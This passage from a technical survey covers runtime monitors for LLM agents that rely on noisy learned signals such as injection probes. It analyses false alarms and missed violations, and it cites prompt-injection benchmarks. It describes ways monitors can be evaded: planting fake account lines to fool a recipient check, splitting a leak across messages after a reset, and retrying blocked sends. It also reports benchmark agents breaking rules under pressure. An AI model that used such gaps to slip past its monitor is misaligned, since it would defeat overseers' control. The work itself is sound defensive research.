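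The office rule does not need a solver. If every uncertain atom occurs with only one polarity and no assumption links the uncertain values, the strict version of the two-threshold monitor already raises an alarm exactly when a violation is certain. The strict version sets every uncertain value against an alarm, and the resulting labels form one of the compatible traces. If it raises no alarm, that trace contains no violation, so a violation was not certain.

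Kallwies and colleagues showed that a perfect monitor needs only constant memory if all its inputs are Boolean, or if it does only linear arithmetic on numbers. For rules that combine the two, such as comparing running totals with a limit, they gave an example in which the memory needed grows with the number of unknown inputs. A monitor that turns scores into atoms before evaluating its formulas stays in the Boolean case, but one that keeps unknown scores inside its formulas may only be able to give verdicts that are sound but not perfect.

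Another test used recordings of two car trips and a set of about 50 formulas for checking exhaust emissions. The monitor still gave the right answer when 20% of the readings were off by up to 7%. When readings were missing and it had no assumptions, it could not reach any definite verdict. When it assumed that values such as speed and altitude change only a little between readings, it could reach the right verdict with up to 4% of the inputs missing.

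These guarantees cover values that the monitor treats as unknown or as known only within a range. If a label is definite but wrong, or an assumption is false, the true trace is no longer among the compatible traces and the guarantees don't apply.

### How much corruption a rule can tolerate

Another approach allows definite labels to be wrong but limits how many. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* by Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) uses a logic called EDMon, which has operators for different kinds of noise between a system and its monitor. The corruption operator, "cor", replaces at most one state in the part of the trace sent so far with any other state, so applying it *l* times changes at most *l* states. Other operators lose a state, repeat one or swap two neighbouring states.

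A property is immune to a kind of noise if that noise can never change whether the property holds. "*inj* is true infinitely often" is immune to corruption, because corruption changes only finitely many steps and leaves infinitely many intact. "*inj* is never true" is not immune, because one wrong firing makes it false.

However, immunity to corruption is of little use for raising alarms. Corruption can turn any beginning of a run into any other beginning of the same length by changing one state at a time. If one beginning settles an immune property, every beginning of that length must settle it the same way, so the property is either true of all runs or false of all runs. A monitor can therefore never decide an immune property that is true of some runs and false of others.

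If the number of corrupted steps is limited, a monitor can still draw conclusions by counting. Ferguson and colleagues look for tests on the received trace that guarantee a property of the original. Let *B* be any combination of atoms at a single step. They proved that if at most *l* steps are corrupted and *B* appears at *k* + *l* or more steps of the received trace, then *B* held at *k* or more steps of the original, because at most *l* of the appearances can be false. They also proved that no weaker test works. If *B* appears at only *k* + *l* − 1 steps, *l* of those appearances could be false, which would leave only *k* − 1 real ones.

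Suppose a rule requires that *inj* never be true, and the probe is wrong at no more than one step per run. An alarm at the second firing is then sound, because at least one of the two firings must be real, but an alarm at the first could be false. To catch every violation, the monitor would have to raise an alarm even on runs with no firings, because the probe's one error could be a missed injection.

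In the office run, *inj* fires only once, at step 3, so a monitor that waited for a second firing would let the client list go out. The limit on errors is also hard to justify for a probe, since a harmless phrase that triggers it once will probably trigger it in every email that contains the phrase. A fixed limit becomes less plausible as runs get longer, too. The theorem fits better where failures are rare and unrelated, as with glitches in a data link.

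EDMon's corruption model is too pessimistic for agents in one respect, because it replaces the whole state, including the logged atoms. If only the learned atoms can be wrong, corruption cannot affect any rule that does not mention them.

### Splitting a rule by kind of atom

Some policies are already lists of rules, all of which the agent must obey. If a rule uses only logged atoms, an operator can monitor it separately, and errors in a probe cannot affect its verdict. Progression makes this easy because, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, it keeps the rules separate and can report which one the agent broke. Merging the rules into a single alarm would hide which rule was broken, so the operator could no longer tell reliable alarms from doubtful ones.

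The office rule is not a list, since its alarm condition joins *send* and a part that depends on *inj* with "and". An alarm still proves that the agent was sending an external message, however bad the probe is. But a missed injection can suppress the alarm. To get complete detection without relying on the probe, the developer can replace *inj* with a logged atom that is true whenever *inj* is, and possibly more often. One candidate is *outside*, which is true if the tool result contains text from outside the company. If planted instructions can come only from outside, the condition

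*send* and (not *approved* since *outside*)

holds at every step where the original condition holds, because "since" is monotone.

The broader rule raises an alarm at steps 2 and 5 of the office run, so it also flags the reply that the user had asked for. The probe can then determine how the monitor responds. If only the broader rule raises an alarm, the monitor asks the user to confirm the message, and if the original rule does too, it blocks the message. When the probe misses the planted request, the user is still asked to confirm before the client list goes out. This guarantee holds only as long as the probe does not cancel confirmations. If the operator gets tired of them and skips them whenever *inj* is false, detection depends on the probe again.

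### What logged atoms can guarantee

Agent-C shows how much a monitor can guarantee when it relies on logs. Its rules require, for example, that an agent identify a user before looking up an order, and that the order belong to that user. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the run could still finish without breaking the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver times out, so a timeout never lets a forbidden call through, though it can block a permitted one.

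Kamath and colleagues proved that a trace that obeys the rules still obeys them after any call Agent-C allows, so by induction every run that ends normally obeys the rules. They also tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24% of 17 tasks in which the user pushed for something forbidden. With Agent-C, both figures were 100%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. The rise in completed tasks is more informative than the perfect scores, which the theorem predicts, because it shows that strict enforcement need not make an agent less useful when the rules are specific enough.

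The theorem assumes that the log and the tools' databases are correct, and that no other process changes the databases during the run. The logged atom "the user agreed" is particularly doubtful. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed" to record that a user has agreed to an action. The log shows reliably whether the agent called this tool, but the agent could call it when the user has not agreed. The atom could then be wrongly true, and because the alarm condition negates it, that error hides violations. A confirmation button in the user interface would be a safer source.

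The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues contains a real case of wrong logged atoms. They applied their five approval rules to STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that cause harm through a series of tool calls that each look harmless. The rules flagged 347 of the attacks (72%), and four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, all flagged the same 347. This agreement is strong evidence that the temporal reasoning was right, but all four programs received the same labels, which came from matching keywords in tool names. The keywords gave exactly the right label for 47 of the 54 tool names that people had also labelled by hand.

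In an early version of the keyword list, the keyword "ack", meant to detect approvals, matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The list also classified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. On AgentDojo, correcting both mistakes raised the detection rate for successful attacks by 8.5 percentage points and lowered the firing rate on benign runs by 2.4 points. The polarity argument predicts both changes, because a false approval hides violations and a false payment causes false alarms.

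An attacker can also cause such errors. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a more precise rule for bank transfers, which fires only if the recipient has never appeared in the account data. It flagged 24% of benign banking runs and 70% of successful attacks, while the general payment rule flagged 44% and 79%. But the atom "known recipient" came from text in the trace, some of which came from the attacker. When they planted one line formatted like an account entry, 94% of the runs the rule had flagged passed as clean. They then changed the atom so that a recipient counted as known only if its name came back from a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged as many attacks and benign runs as before. The fix would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

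### Where the log is too thin

An alarm is sound, as defined here, if the run violated the rule as written. The approval rules' alarms on benign AgentDojo runs were mostly sound in this sense, because the recordings contained no approvals.

Better record-keeping alone would not have solved this. Each of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains only one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve anything afterwards. In STAC the user can speak several times, but only 3 of the 483 recordings contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, whose rules require the agent to ask for confirmation, they found that 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data. Approval rules could therefore work as intended there, but τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the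 rules would catch.

Some harms leave no distinctive pattern in even a complete record of tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, compared with 16% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm lay in what the agent wrote, such as a privacy leak, misinformation or dangerous advice. A monitor for such harms needs an atom that judges text, and its alarms are sound only if that atom is never wrongly true where it occurs without "not".

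## How errors in atoms become false alarms and missed violations

A probe that fires wrongly at only one harmless step in a hundred can still be too inaccurate for a monitor, because the monitor uses the probe's output at every step of a run and one wrong value can be enough to cause an alarm. Ferguson and colleagues describe much of the research on noisy runtime verification as classificatory, meaning that it identifies which properties a given kind of noise can affect. An operator who relies on a learned atom also needs to know how often errors will change the verdict, and has to work this out from the atom's error rates.

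### From one step to a whole run

Call the atom *a*. Its step false-alarm rate *p* is the chance that it is wrongly true at a step where it does not hold, and its step miss rate *q* is the chance that it is wrongly false at a step where it does. Suppose *a* is really false at all *n* steps of a run. The monitor then evaluates "once *a*" correctly only if every label is right. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so "once *a*" comes out wrongly true with probability

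1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If errors at different steps are not independent, the error rate per step, *p*, only limits the probability that a run of *n* steps contains at least one wrong label. Gao shows that this probability lies between *p* and min(1, *np*). It is at least *p* because a wrong label at any one step is enough, and at most *np* because it cannot exceed the sum of the error probabilities at the separate steps. It equals *p* if the labels in a run are either all wrong or all right, and *np* if no run contains more than one wrong label.

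Suppose an office run has 50 steps, with no planted instruction and no approval, and the agent sends one external message at the last step. A wrong *inj* at any step leaves the monitor armed when the message goes out, so the false-alarm rate per run is the chance of at least one wrong *inj*.

| Step false-alarm rate | Run rate if errors are independent | Lowest possible run rate | Highest possible run rate |
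|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.02% | 1% |

If an atom fires wrongly on 1% of harmless steps, about two harmless runs in five raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless runs, the operator needs an atom that fires wrongly on only about 0.02% of harmless steps, or one in 5,000. Whether errors at different steps are independent hardly matters for this target, because the highest possible share of harmless runs with an alarm is also 1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines false-alarm risk as the chance that any step of a safe output crosses the threshold.

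Retries add opportunities for error. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per opportunity grows to 22.6% over five independent opportunities, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Raising the threshold to compensate can make detection worse. In tests on AgentDojo, Gao set a separate threshold for each number of attempts per task, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of tasks. A monitor that used the visible text caught 5 of 14 tasks with a successful injection when each task had one attempt, but only 2 of 38 when each had ten. These counts are small, and detection did not decline steadily when the limit was 10%.

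### Historically and since

"Historically *a*" behaves like "once *a*" with the two kinds of error swapped. A single missed step makes it wrongly false, but it becomes wrongly true only if the labels are wrong at every step where *a* failed. The table ignores errors at other steps that cancel the mistake.

| What really happened | Wrong result | Chance if errors are independent | Range without independence |
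|---|---|---|---|
| *a* never held in *n* steps | "once *a*" is true | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> | *p* to min(1, *np*) |
| *a* held at *k* steps | "once *a*" is false | *q*<sup>*k*</sup> | max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *q*)) to *q* |
| *a* held at all *n* steps | "historically *a*" is false | 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> | *q* to min(1, *nq*) |
| *a* failed at *k* steps | "historically *a*" is true | *p*<sup>*k*</sup> | max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *p*)) to *p* |

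The third row describes how the backup rule misses violations. The rule's alarm condition is equivalent to "*delete* and historically not *considered*". If the agent never considers a backup, "not *considered*" is true at every step, but a single wrong firing of the classifier by the time of the deletion is enough to suppress the alarm. With a 1% chance of a wrong firing at each of 50 steps, the monitor misses 39.5% of the violating deletions, by the same calculation as for the office rule's false alarms.

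For "since", the number of steps at which a false firing matters depends on the log. In the condition "not *approved* since *inj*", an approval cancels all earlier false firings of *inj*, so only the step of the latest approval and the steps after it count. If there are ten such steps and *inj* falsely fires with probability 1% at each, the monitor has a 9.6% chance of being wrongly armed at the last one.

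Approvals therefore make an alarm on any one message less likely, but they may not make an alarm somewhere in the run less likely. Suppose a 50-step run consists of five stretches of ten steps, each starting with an approval and ending with a message. A false firing anywhere in a stretch causes an alarm at its last step, so 39.5% of harmless runs still contain at least one alarm. Approvals do reduce the average number of false alarms per run, from 1.26 to 0.48.

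If *approved* were also a learned atom, its errors could make the monitor miss violations. Suppose *inj* has an 80% chance of firing when the agent takes up a planted instruction, the message follows 20 steps later, and *approved* is wrongly true at 1% of steps. The monitor detects the violation only if *inj* fires and *approved* stays false for all 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.8 × 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 65%. Without independence, it can be from 60% to 80%. A longer delay lowers the detection rate further, although the monitor's logic handles any delay correctly.

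These formulas assume that the labels do not affect the agent. In practice, a monitor that blocks a message can cause the agent to try something else, which changes the rest of the run. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Murray, 2021) deals with a similar problem for a car that has to respond to a pedestrian. The method combines the car's controller with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier mistakes each class for another. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The method then uses the chain to calculate the probability that the car satisfies a temporal rule. But a confusion matrix contains only average error rates, so it cannot show whether a classifier that has just made a mistake is likely to repeat it.

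### When real violations are rare

How seriously an operator should take an alarm depends on both the run false-alarm rate and the share of runs that contain a real violation. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a violation, that the monitor catches 80% of these, and that the other runs have the 50-step form described above. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain a violation and the monitor catches 80 of them. At a step false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raises about 39,460 false alarms, so only 0.2% of its alarms are real. Lowering the step rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to about 4,870, and 1.6% of alarms are then real.

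| Runs with a real violation | Share of alarms that are real, 1% step rate | Share that are real, 0.1% step rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 94% |

The bottom row resembles a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs. A monitor that looks precise there can give a reviewer far more false alarms than real ones when used in an office where attacks are rare, even if its error rates stay the same. For half of the alarms to be real when one run in 1,000 is bad, the rate of wrong firings per step would have to be about 0.0016%, or one in roughly 62,000 steps.

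Whether a low share is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it only sends the run to a second classifier that uses more compute, 1.6% may be fine. If it asks the user to confirm a message, users will soon click "yes" out of habit.

### Errors with a common cause

In practice, errors are rarely independent. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies reward machines, small automata that track an agent's progress through a task from the values of atoms. In one example, a household robot has to make sure that the dishes are clean, and there is a one-in-three chance that they were clean from the start. The robot cannot tell until it enters the kitchen. If the formula for "once" treats each step as a new one-in-three chance, it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)<sup>*t*</sup> that the dishes have been clean at some point after *t* steps. After ten steps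 this is 98%, but the correct probability is still one in three, because the dishes do not change while the robot waits outside.

Li and colleagues warn that an automaton's estimated state can quickly diverge from reality when its labels are wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that work in this field still commonly assumes perfect labels.

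The dependence between a probe's errors has several likely causes. A language model computes each activation from all the text before it, so one odd passage can affect the probe's scores at many later steps. An agent may also open the same email twice, or handle a folder of emails written from one template. If the template contains a phrase that the probe mistakes for an instruction, the probe will probably fire on all of them. In Gao's AgentDojo test at the 5% limit, both of the text-based monitor's false alarms came from Slack tasks. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% for harmless Slack cases and 2.7% overall. Two false alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with errors depending on the type of task.

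Clustering has opposite effects on false alarms and misses. When false firings are concentrated in a few runs, fewer runs raise an alarm for the same rate of false firings per step, though the affected runs may raise many. But clustered misses remove the benefit of repeated evidence. Suppose an agent takes up a planted instruction at three steps and the probe misses 20% of such steps. The probability of missing all three is 0.8% if the misses are independent, but 20% if the probe misses the instruction for the same reason each time.

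Two atoms at the same step can also share errors, especially when both come from the same hidden state. Take two linear probes that compute the scores *w*<sub>1</sub> · *h* and *w*<sub>2</sub> · *h* from one activation *h*. If Σ is the matrix describing how the entries of *h* vary together across harmless text, the covariance of the two scores is

*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>2</sub>.

This is zero only in special cases. When it is positive, text that pushes one score towards its threshold tends to raise the other too. If developers train both probes on the same examples, both can also learn the same misleading pattern, such as a message's position in the conversation.

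This matters when a developer joins two learned atoms with "and" to reduce false alarms. Suppose each is wrongly true at 1% of harmless steps and correctly true at 80% of the steps where both should hold. If *x* and *y* are the two probabilities of firing and *r* is the correlation between the firings, both fire together with probability

*xy* + *r*√(*x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*)).

The last row of the table assumes that different steps are independent and that any joint firing causes an alarm.

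| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire correctly at one step | 64% | 66% | 80% |
| Both fire wrongly at one harmless step | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% |
| At least one false alarm in 50 harmless steps | 0.5% | 5.3% | 39.5% |

If the two atoms' errors are independent, the second atom reduces false alarms at a single step by a factor of 100. With a correlation of only 0.1, the factor falls to about nine. If the two atoms always fire together, the second adds nothing. A developer therefore has to measure how often both atoms are wrong at once, because this can't be calculated from their separate error rates. Similarly, according to *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), multiplying the confidences of several monitors presumes that the assumptions they check are independent and that every monitor is perfectly calibrated.

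Atoms from different sources, such as a probe and a chain-of-thought classifier, may have less correlated errors. But the classifier labels a passage later than the probe scores the tool result, and if the two values are recorded at different steps, a formula that joins them with "and" is false even though both labels are right. Distributed systems have a similar problem with clocks. In *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2016), Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues analysed monitors that check whether conditions on several machines hold at the same time. They found that a wrong assumption about how far the clocks differ can cause both false alarms and misses, and that accuracy can change abruptly over a narrow range of clock differences. An agent's developer can avoid the problem by assigning both labels to the tool result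 they concern.

### Waiting for a second positive step

A common fix is to require two firings in a row. In the office rule, this means replacing *inj* with "*inj* and previous *inj*". If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false firing, each of the 49 pairs of neighbouring steps in a 50-step run has a 0.01% chance of two false firings. This lowers the false-alarm rate per run from 39.5% to about 0.5%.

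The improvement is much smaller if false firings tend to repeat. The next table keeps the overall step rate at 1% but varies the chance that a false firing is followed by another at the next step.

| Chance that a false firing repeats | Run false-alarm rate, one firing required | Run false-alarm rate, two in a row required |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 22.8% | 11.8% |
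| 90% | 5.8% | 5.1% |

The repair cuts the rate by a factor of about 80 if errors are independent, but only by half if false firings repeat half the time, and hardly at all if they repeat 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' mining robot has the same problem. When the robot wrongly identifies a square as containing gold and keeps digging there, a method that assumes independent labels assigns a higher and higher probability to the robot having found some. But either every dig in that square produces gold or none does, so the later digs add no information.

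The repair also lowers detection, because the monitor now needs two detections in a row. If an event lasts two steps and the probe detects each with an independent probability of 80%, the monitor catches it 64% of the time. It catches a three-step event 77% of the time, because detecting either the first two steps or the last two is enough. If the event lasts only one step, like the injection in the office run, the monitor can catch it only if the probe also fires falsely on the step before or after.

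Persistence therefore suits atoms that describe a lasting condition, such as "the agent is working on a task the user did not set". For a brief event, a developer could instead look for a second kind of evidence, as long as its errors are not too closely correlated with those of the first.

### How well language models label and judge

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether imperfect labels can still produce a good monitor. Their experiments used three text-based environments, in which language-model agents received a task and a list of rules:

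| Environment | Task | Rules | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | After taking an item, examine it at the next step |
| ScienceWorld | Measure temperature with a thermometer | 5 | Measure a substance before putting it in a box |

The agents sometimes broke the rules, and Alamdari and colleagues compared four ways of finding the violations in the agents' logs. In the first, a language model judged the whole log against rules written in ordinary English. The second also gave the model one to three examples per rule of agents obeying or breaking it. The third added a list of the atoms that were actually true at each step. In the fourth, a language model only labelled the atoms, and TRAC worked out the verdicts.

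The evaluation measured F1 scores over 40 runs. F1 combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are reported) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). TRAC with a language-model labeller scored highest throughout, and even with small labellers it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge. Giving the judges the correct atom values did not reliably raise their scores, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in reasoning about the order and timing of events.

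The comparison favours TRAC in one way, because the correct answers came from the same TRAC variant with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling mistakes, while a judge could also lose points by treating the steps after a violation differently from that variant.

Accuracy varied more between environments than between models:

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
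|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

On IPC-Trucks, the largest models were no better than the smallest. Perhaps they all made errors on the same atoms, such as whether an area inside the truck was free, which may depend on many earlier actions. If so, using a larger model as the labeller or taking a vote among several models would not help much.

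By the earlier calculation, even 98% accuracy would produce a false alarm in 64% of 50-step runs if errors were independent and each could cause an alarm. TRAC's good results are consistent with this. Many wrong labels do not affect the result because the rule does not depend on that atom at that step. Some of the rules cover only one or two steps, which leaves little time for errors to accumulate. F1 also counts every correct finding in a log, whereas the run false-alarm rate counts a whole run as a failure after a single mistake. F1 includes precision, which would drop if violations became rarer. The experiments are therefore good evidence for separating labelling from temporal reasoning, but they do not establish that a 98% accurate atom is good enough for an alarm on rare attacks.

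A second set of experiments tested the judges' temporal reasoning by itself. Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs with steps such as a red oval with a number next to a deer, so that labelling was trivial. The judges had to decide whether a log satisfied either a simple rule, "eventually *A*, and at some later step *B*", or a complex one, a tree of such sequences with 16 branches. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

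They varied three things:

- **The distance between events**, from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, smaller models began to get worse at a distance of about 10 and fell to nearly chance level, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the strongest models got worse too.
- **The number of rules**, from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as the number grew, notably for smaller models with simple rules and for all models with complex ones.
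- **The number of objects described at each step.** The additional objects multiplied the atoms but had no bearing on the rule. Again, smaller models got worse on the simple rule, and the strongest ones did so only on the complex rule.

In a separate test, neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula reliably helped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably handle longer distances and more rules. Alamdari and colleagues did not run TRAC on these logs because it makes no mistakes at any distance when the labels are correct.

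The office monitor can hold its stored bit for 1,000 steps as easily as for ten, but distance still matters with learned atoms because each additional step gives the probe another chance to set the bit wrongly. If the probe fires wrongly on 0.1% of steps, a monitor that watches 1,000 harmless steps without an approval has a 63% chance of ending up wrongly armed. More rules and more atoms also create more chances for error, though rules that share an atom will often fail together. A developer who moves the temporal reasoning out of the language model therefore still has reason to use few learned atoms and to limit how long each one can influence a verdict.

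### Recovering from one bad label

When verdicts are permanent, a single false firing can make a monitor useless for the rest of the run. TRAC's variant with reset reports a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied", then restores the original rule, clears the stored witness and continues with the next step. Resetting also lets the operator count how often an agent breaks a rule. The idea comes from recovery strategies in business process monitoring.

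Suppose the probe in the office run fires wrongly at step 1 and correctly at step 3, with no approval at any step:

| Step | *inj* | *send* | Permanent verdict | Verdict with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true (wrong) | false | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | false | true | violated | violated, then reset |
| 3 | true | false | violated | undecided |
| 4 | false | false | violated | undecided |
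| 5 | false | true | violated | violated, then reset |

With the permanent verdict, the operator receives no new alarm when the client list goes out at step 5. Reset produces a separate alarm for each message, so the operator can dismiss the first and still receive the second. Reset does not make a first false alarm on a harmless run less likely, and it cannot detect an injection that the probe missed.

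Resetting the monitor after an alarm also discards correct evidence. If the agent splits the client list between two messages, at steps 5 and 6, the monitor raises an alarm at step 5 and then restores the original rule, which holds no record of the injection, so the second message goes through without an alarm. An agent that retried a blocked message would succeed in the same way. A monitor that blocks messages would be safer if it stayed armed after an alarm and was reset only when a reviewer had found that the alarm was false.

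Resetting a monitor after it reports "satisfied" can change what a rule requires. For example, if the rule is "not *send* until *approved*" and the user approves a message at step 4, the monitor reports "satisfied" and resets. When the agent sends the message at step 5, *send* is true and *approved* is false, so the monitor reports a violation. The developer can prevent this by resetting only after violations, or by using an atom that stays true once the user has approved. But if a classifier supplies that atom, one false approval disables the rule for the rest of the run.

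## Verdicts that carry a probability

A monitor that stores one bit ends up in the same state after a false firing as after a real one. It could instead store the probability that it should be armed, and report that the message at step 5 has, say, a 7% probability of breaking the rule. The operator could then choose a response for each probability level.

A probability in a verdict can refer to what has already happened or to what will happen. When a probe fires at step 3, for example, the operator may want to know how likely it is that the agent really took up an instruction. Even if every label so far is correct, the operator may also want to know how likely the agent is to break the rule before the run ends. Many monitors described as probabilistic estimate only the second probability. They assume the labels are correct, so their probabilities do not account for probe errors.

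### A probability for each state of the monitor

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a single reading on the odds that an atom is true:

odds after = odds before × P(reading if the atom is true) / P(reading if it is false).

Suppose the probe fires at 80% of the steps where the atom is true and at 1% of the others, and the atom has a prior probability of one in 1,000. The odds start at 1 to 999. A firing multiplies them by 0.80/0.01 = 80, which gives 80 to 999, or a probability of 7.4%. A second firing raises the odds to 6,400 to 999, or a probability of 86.5%, if both readings concern the same lasting condition and their errors are independent. A reading without a firing multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.99, or about one fifth.

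The office rule needs one more calculation, because it depends on whether *inj* has held at any step since the last approval. Let *r* be the probability, given the reading, that *inj* holds at this step. If the user does not approve anything at this step,

P(armed now) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × P(armed before).

If the user does approve something, P(armed now) is just *r*. This is the one-step-back equation for "since" with probabilities in place of truth values. It assumes that taking up an instruction at one step is independent of doing so at another. With the same error rates, and a prior of one in 1,000 at every step, the office run looks like this:

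| Step | Probe fires | *send* | P(*inj* at this step) | P(armed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | false | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | no | true | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 3 | yes | false | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 4 | no | false | 0.02% | 7.5% |
| 5 | no | true | 0.02% | 7.5% |

At step 5, where the Boolean monitor reports a violation, the probabilistic monitor reports a 7.5% chance of one, which can be enough to act on. If leaking the client list is 100 times as bad as asking the user an unnecessary question, it is better to ask whenever the probability exceeds 1%. The monitor would let the reply at step 2 through and prompt the user about the message at step 5.

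A second firing at step 4 would raise the probability of being armed to only 14%, because in this model the two firings are separate events, each with a 7.4% chance of being real. The 86.5% figure applies to an atom such as "the agent is pursuing a goal it found in a tool result", where both readings are evidence about the same fact.

Logged actions can also serve as evidence. At step 4 the agent fetches the client list. If an agent that has taken up an instruction is 20 times as likely to do this as one that has not, the probability that the agent is armed rises from 7.5% to about 62%. This step has no effect on the original rule, because fetching a list is not one of its atoms.

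The general method is called belief tracking. Let *q* be the state of the monitor's automaton (here, armed or not armed), *x* the hidden state of the system, and *z*<sub>t</sub> the reading at step *t*. The monitor keeps a probability *b*(*q*, *x*) for every pair and updates it by

*b*<sub>t</sub>(*q*′, *x*′) = η · P(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *x*′) · Σ P(*x*′ | *x*) · *b*<sub>t−1</sub>(*q*, *x*).

The sum covers every pair (*q*, *x*) from which the automaton moves to *q*′ when the system's new state is *x*′, and η scales the results so they add up to 1. The probability that the automaton is in state *q* is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs that contain *q*.

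Wilcox (2010) derived this update in an MIT master's thesis, *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems*. The example was a system that steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane, and whose steering actuator can break without any sensor reporting it. The rules could refer to such hidden states, so the thesis covers the case where labels are wrong. Wilcox and Williams (2010) published the method as *Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems*.

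According to the thesis, a monitor has to track pairs because keeping one set of probabilities for the system and another for the automaton, though simpler, treats the two as independent. For the household robot and its dishes, separate tracking gives the mistaken 98%. Tracking pairs gives the correct one in three, because every pair with dirty dishes now also has dirty dishes at all earlier steps. Keeping a probability for every possible history would also be correct, but the number of histories grows exponentially, while each update with *n* pairs takes on the order of *n*² operations.

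### Missing events and unknown choices

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, gave this approach its usual name. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) counts their paper among the oldest on monitoring partly observed runs. Monitoring slows a program down, so their monitor sometimes switches off and misses events. They filled the gaps with a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states are hidden but which emits visible events with known probabilities. During a gap, the model predicts which events might have occurred, and the monitor uses these predictions to spread probability across the automaton's states.

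They tested the method on simulated logs from a Mars rover. The rule was that every command must eventually succeed, with no failure reported in between. They learned the model's probabilities from half of 200 traces, then hid 47% of the events in the other half and calculated the probability that each run had obeyed the rule. They grouped the runs by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share of its runs that had obeyed. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 when they ignored the gaps and checked the rule on the remaining events.

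In this work every recorded event is correct, and the only uncertainty comes from missing events. This assumption fits a chain-of-thought classifier that has no text to tag better than it fits a faulty probe. If the agent writes no reasoning after a tool result, the monitor can use the prior probability of one in 1,000 for *inj* instead of marking it as unknown. After ten such steps, the probability that the monitor is armed is about 1%, which may be low enough to let a message through. But this estimate is right only if missing reasoning is equally likely whether or not *inj* is true. The rover's monitor switched off to save time, whereas a model might be more likely to omit its reasoning when it has taken up a planted instruction.

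Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, report that the calculations often have more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events. A monitor can reduce this overhead by looking up precomputed updates in a table or by approximating the probabilities with a sample of simulated states. Overhead is hardly a concern for the office monitor, which does a few multiplications per tool call. Training data are a bigger problem, because Bartocci and Grosu learn the hidden Markov model from complete traces. For a learned atom, a complete trace would be one in which someone has established the true value at every step.

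Some behaviour has no sensible probability. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits near the runway. The aircraft's perception module reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but nobody can say how likely the driver is to cross. They model this as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with added choices whose probabilities are unknown. The monitor calculates the risk for every way of making the choices and reports the highest. For an office agent, an attacker's decisions about when and how to plant instructions could be modelled as such choices.

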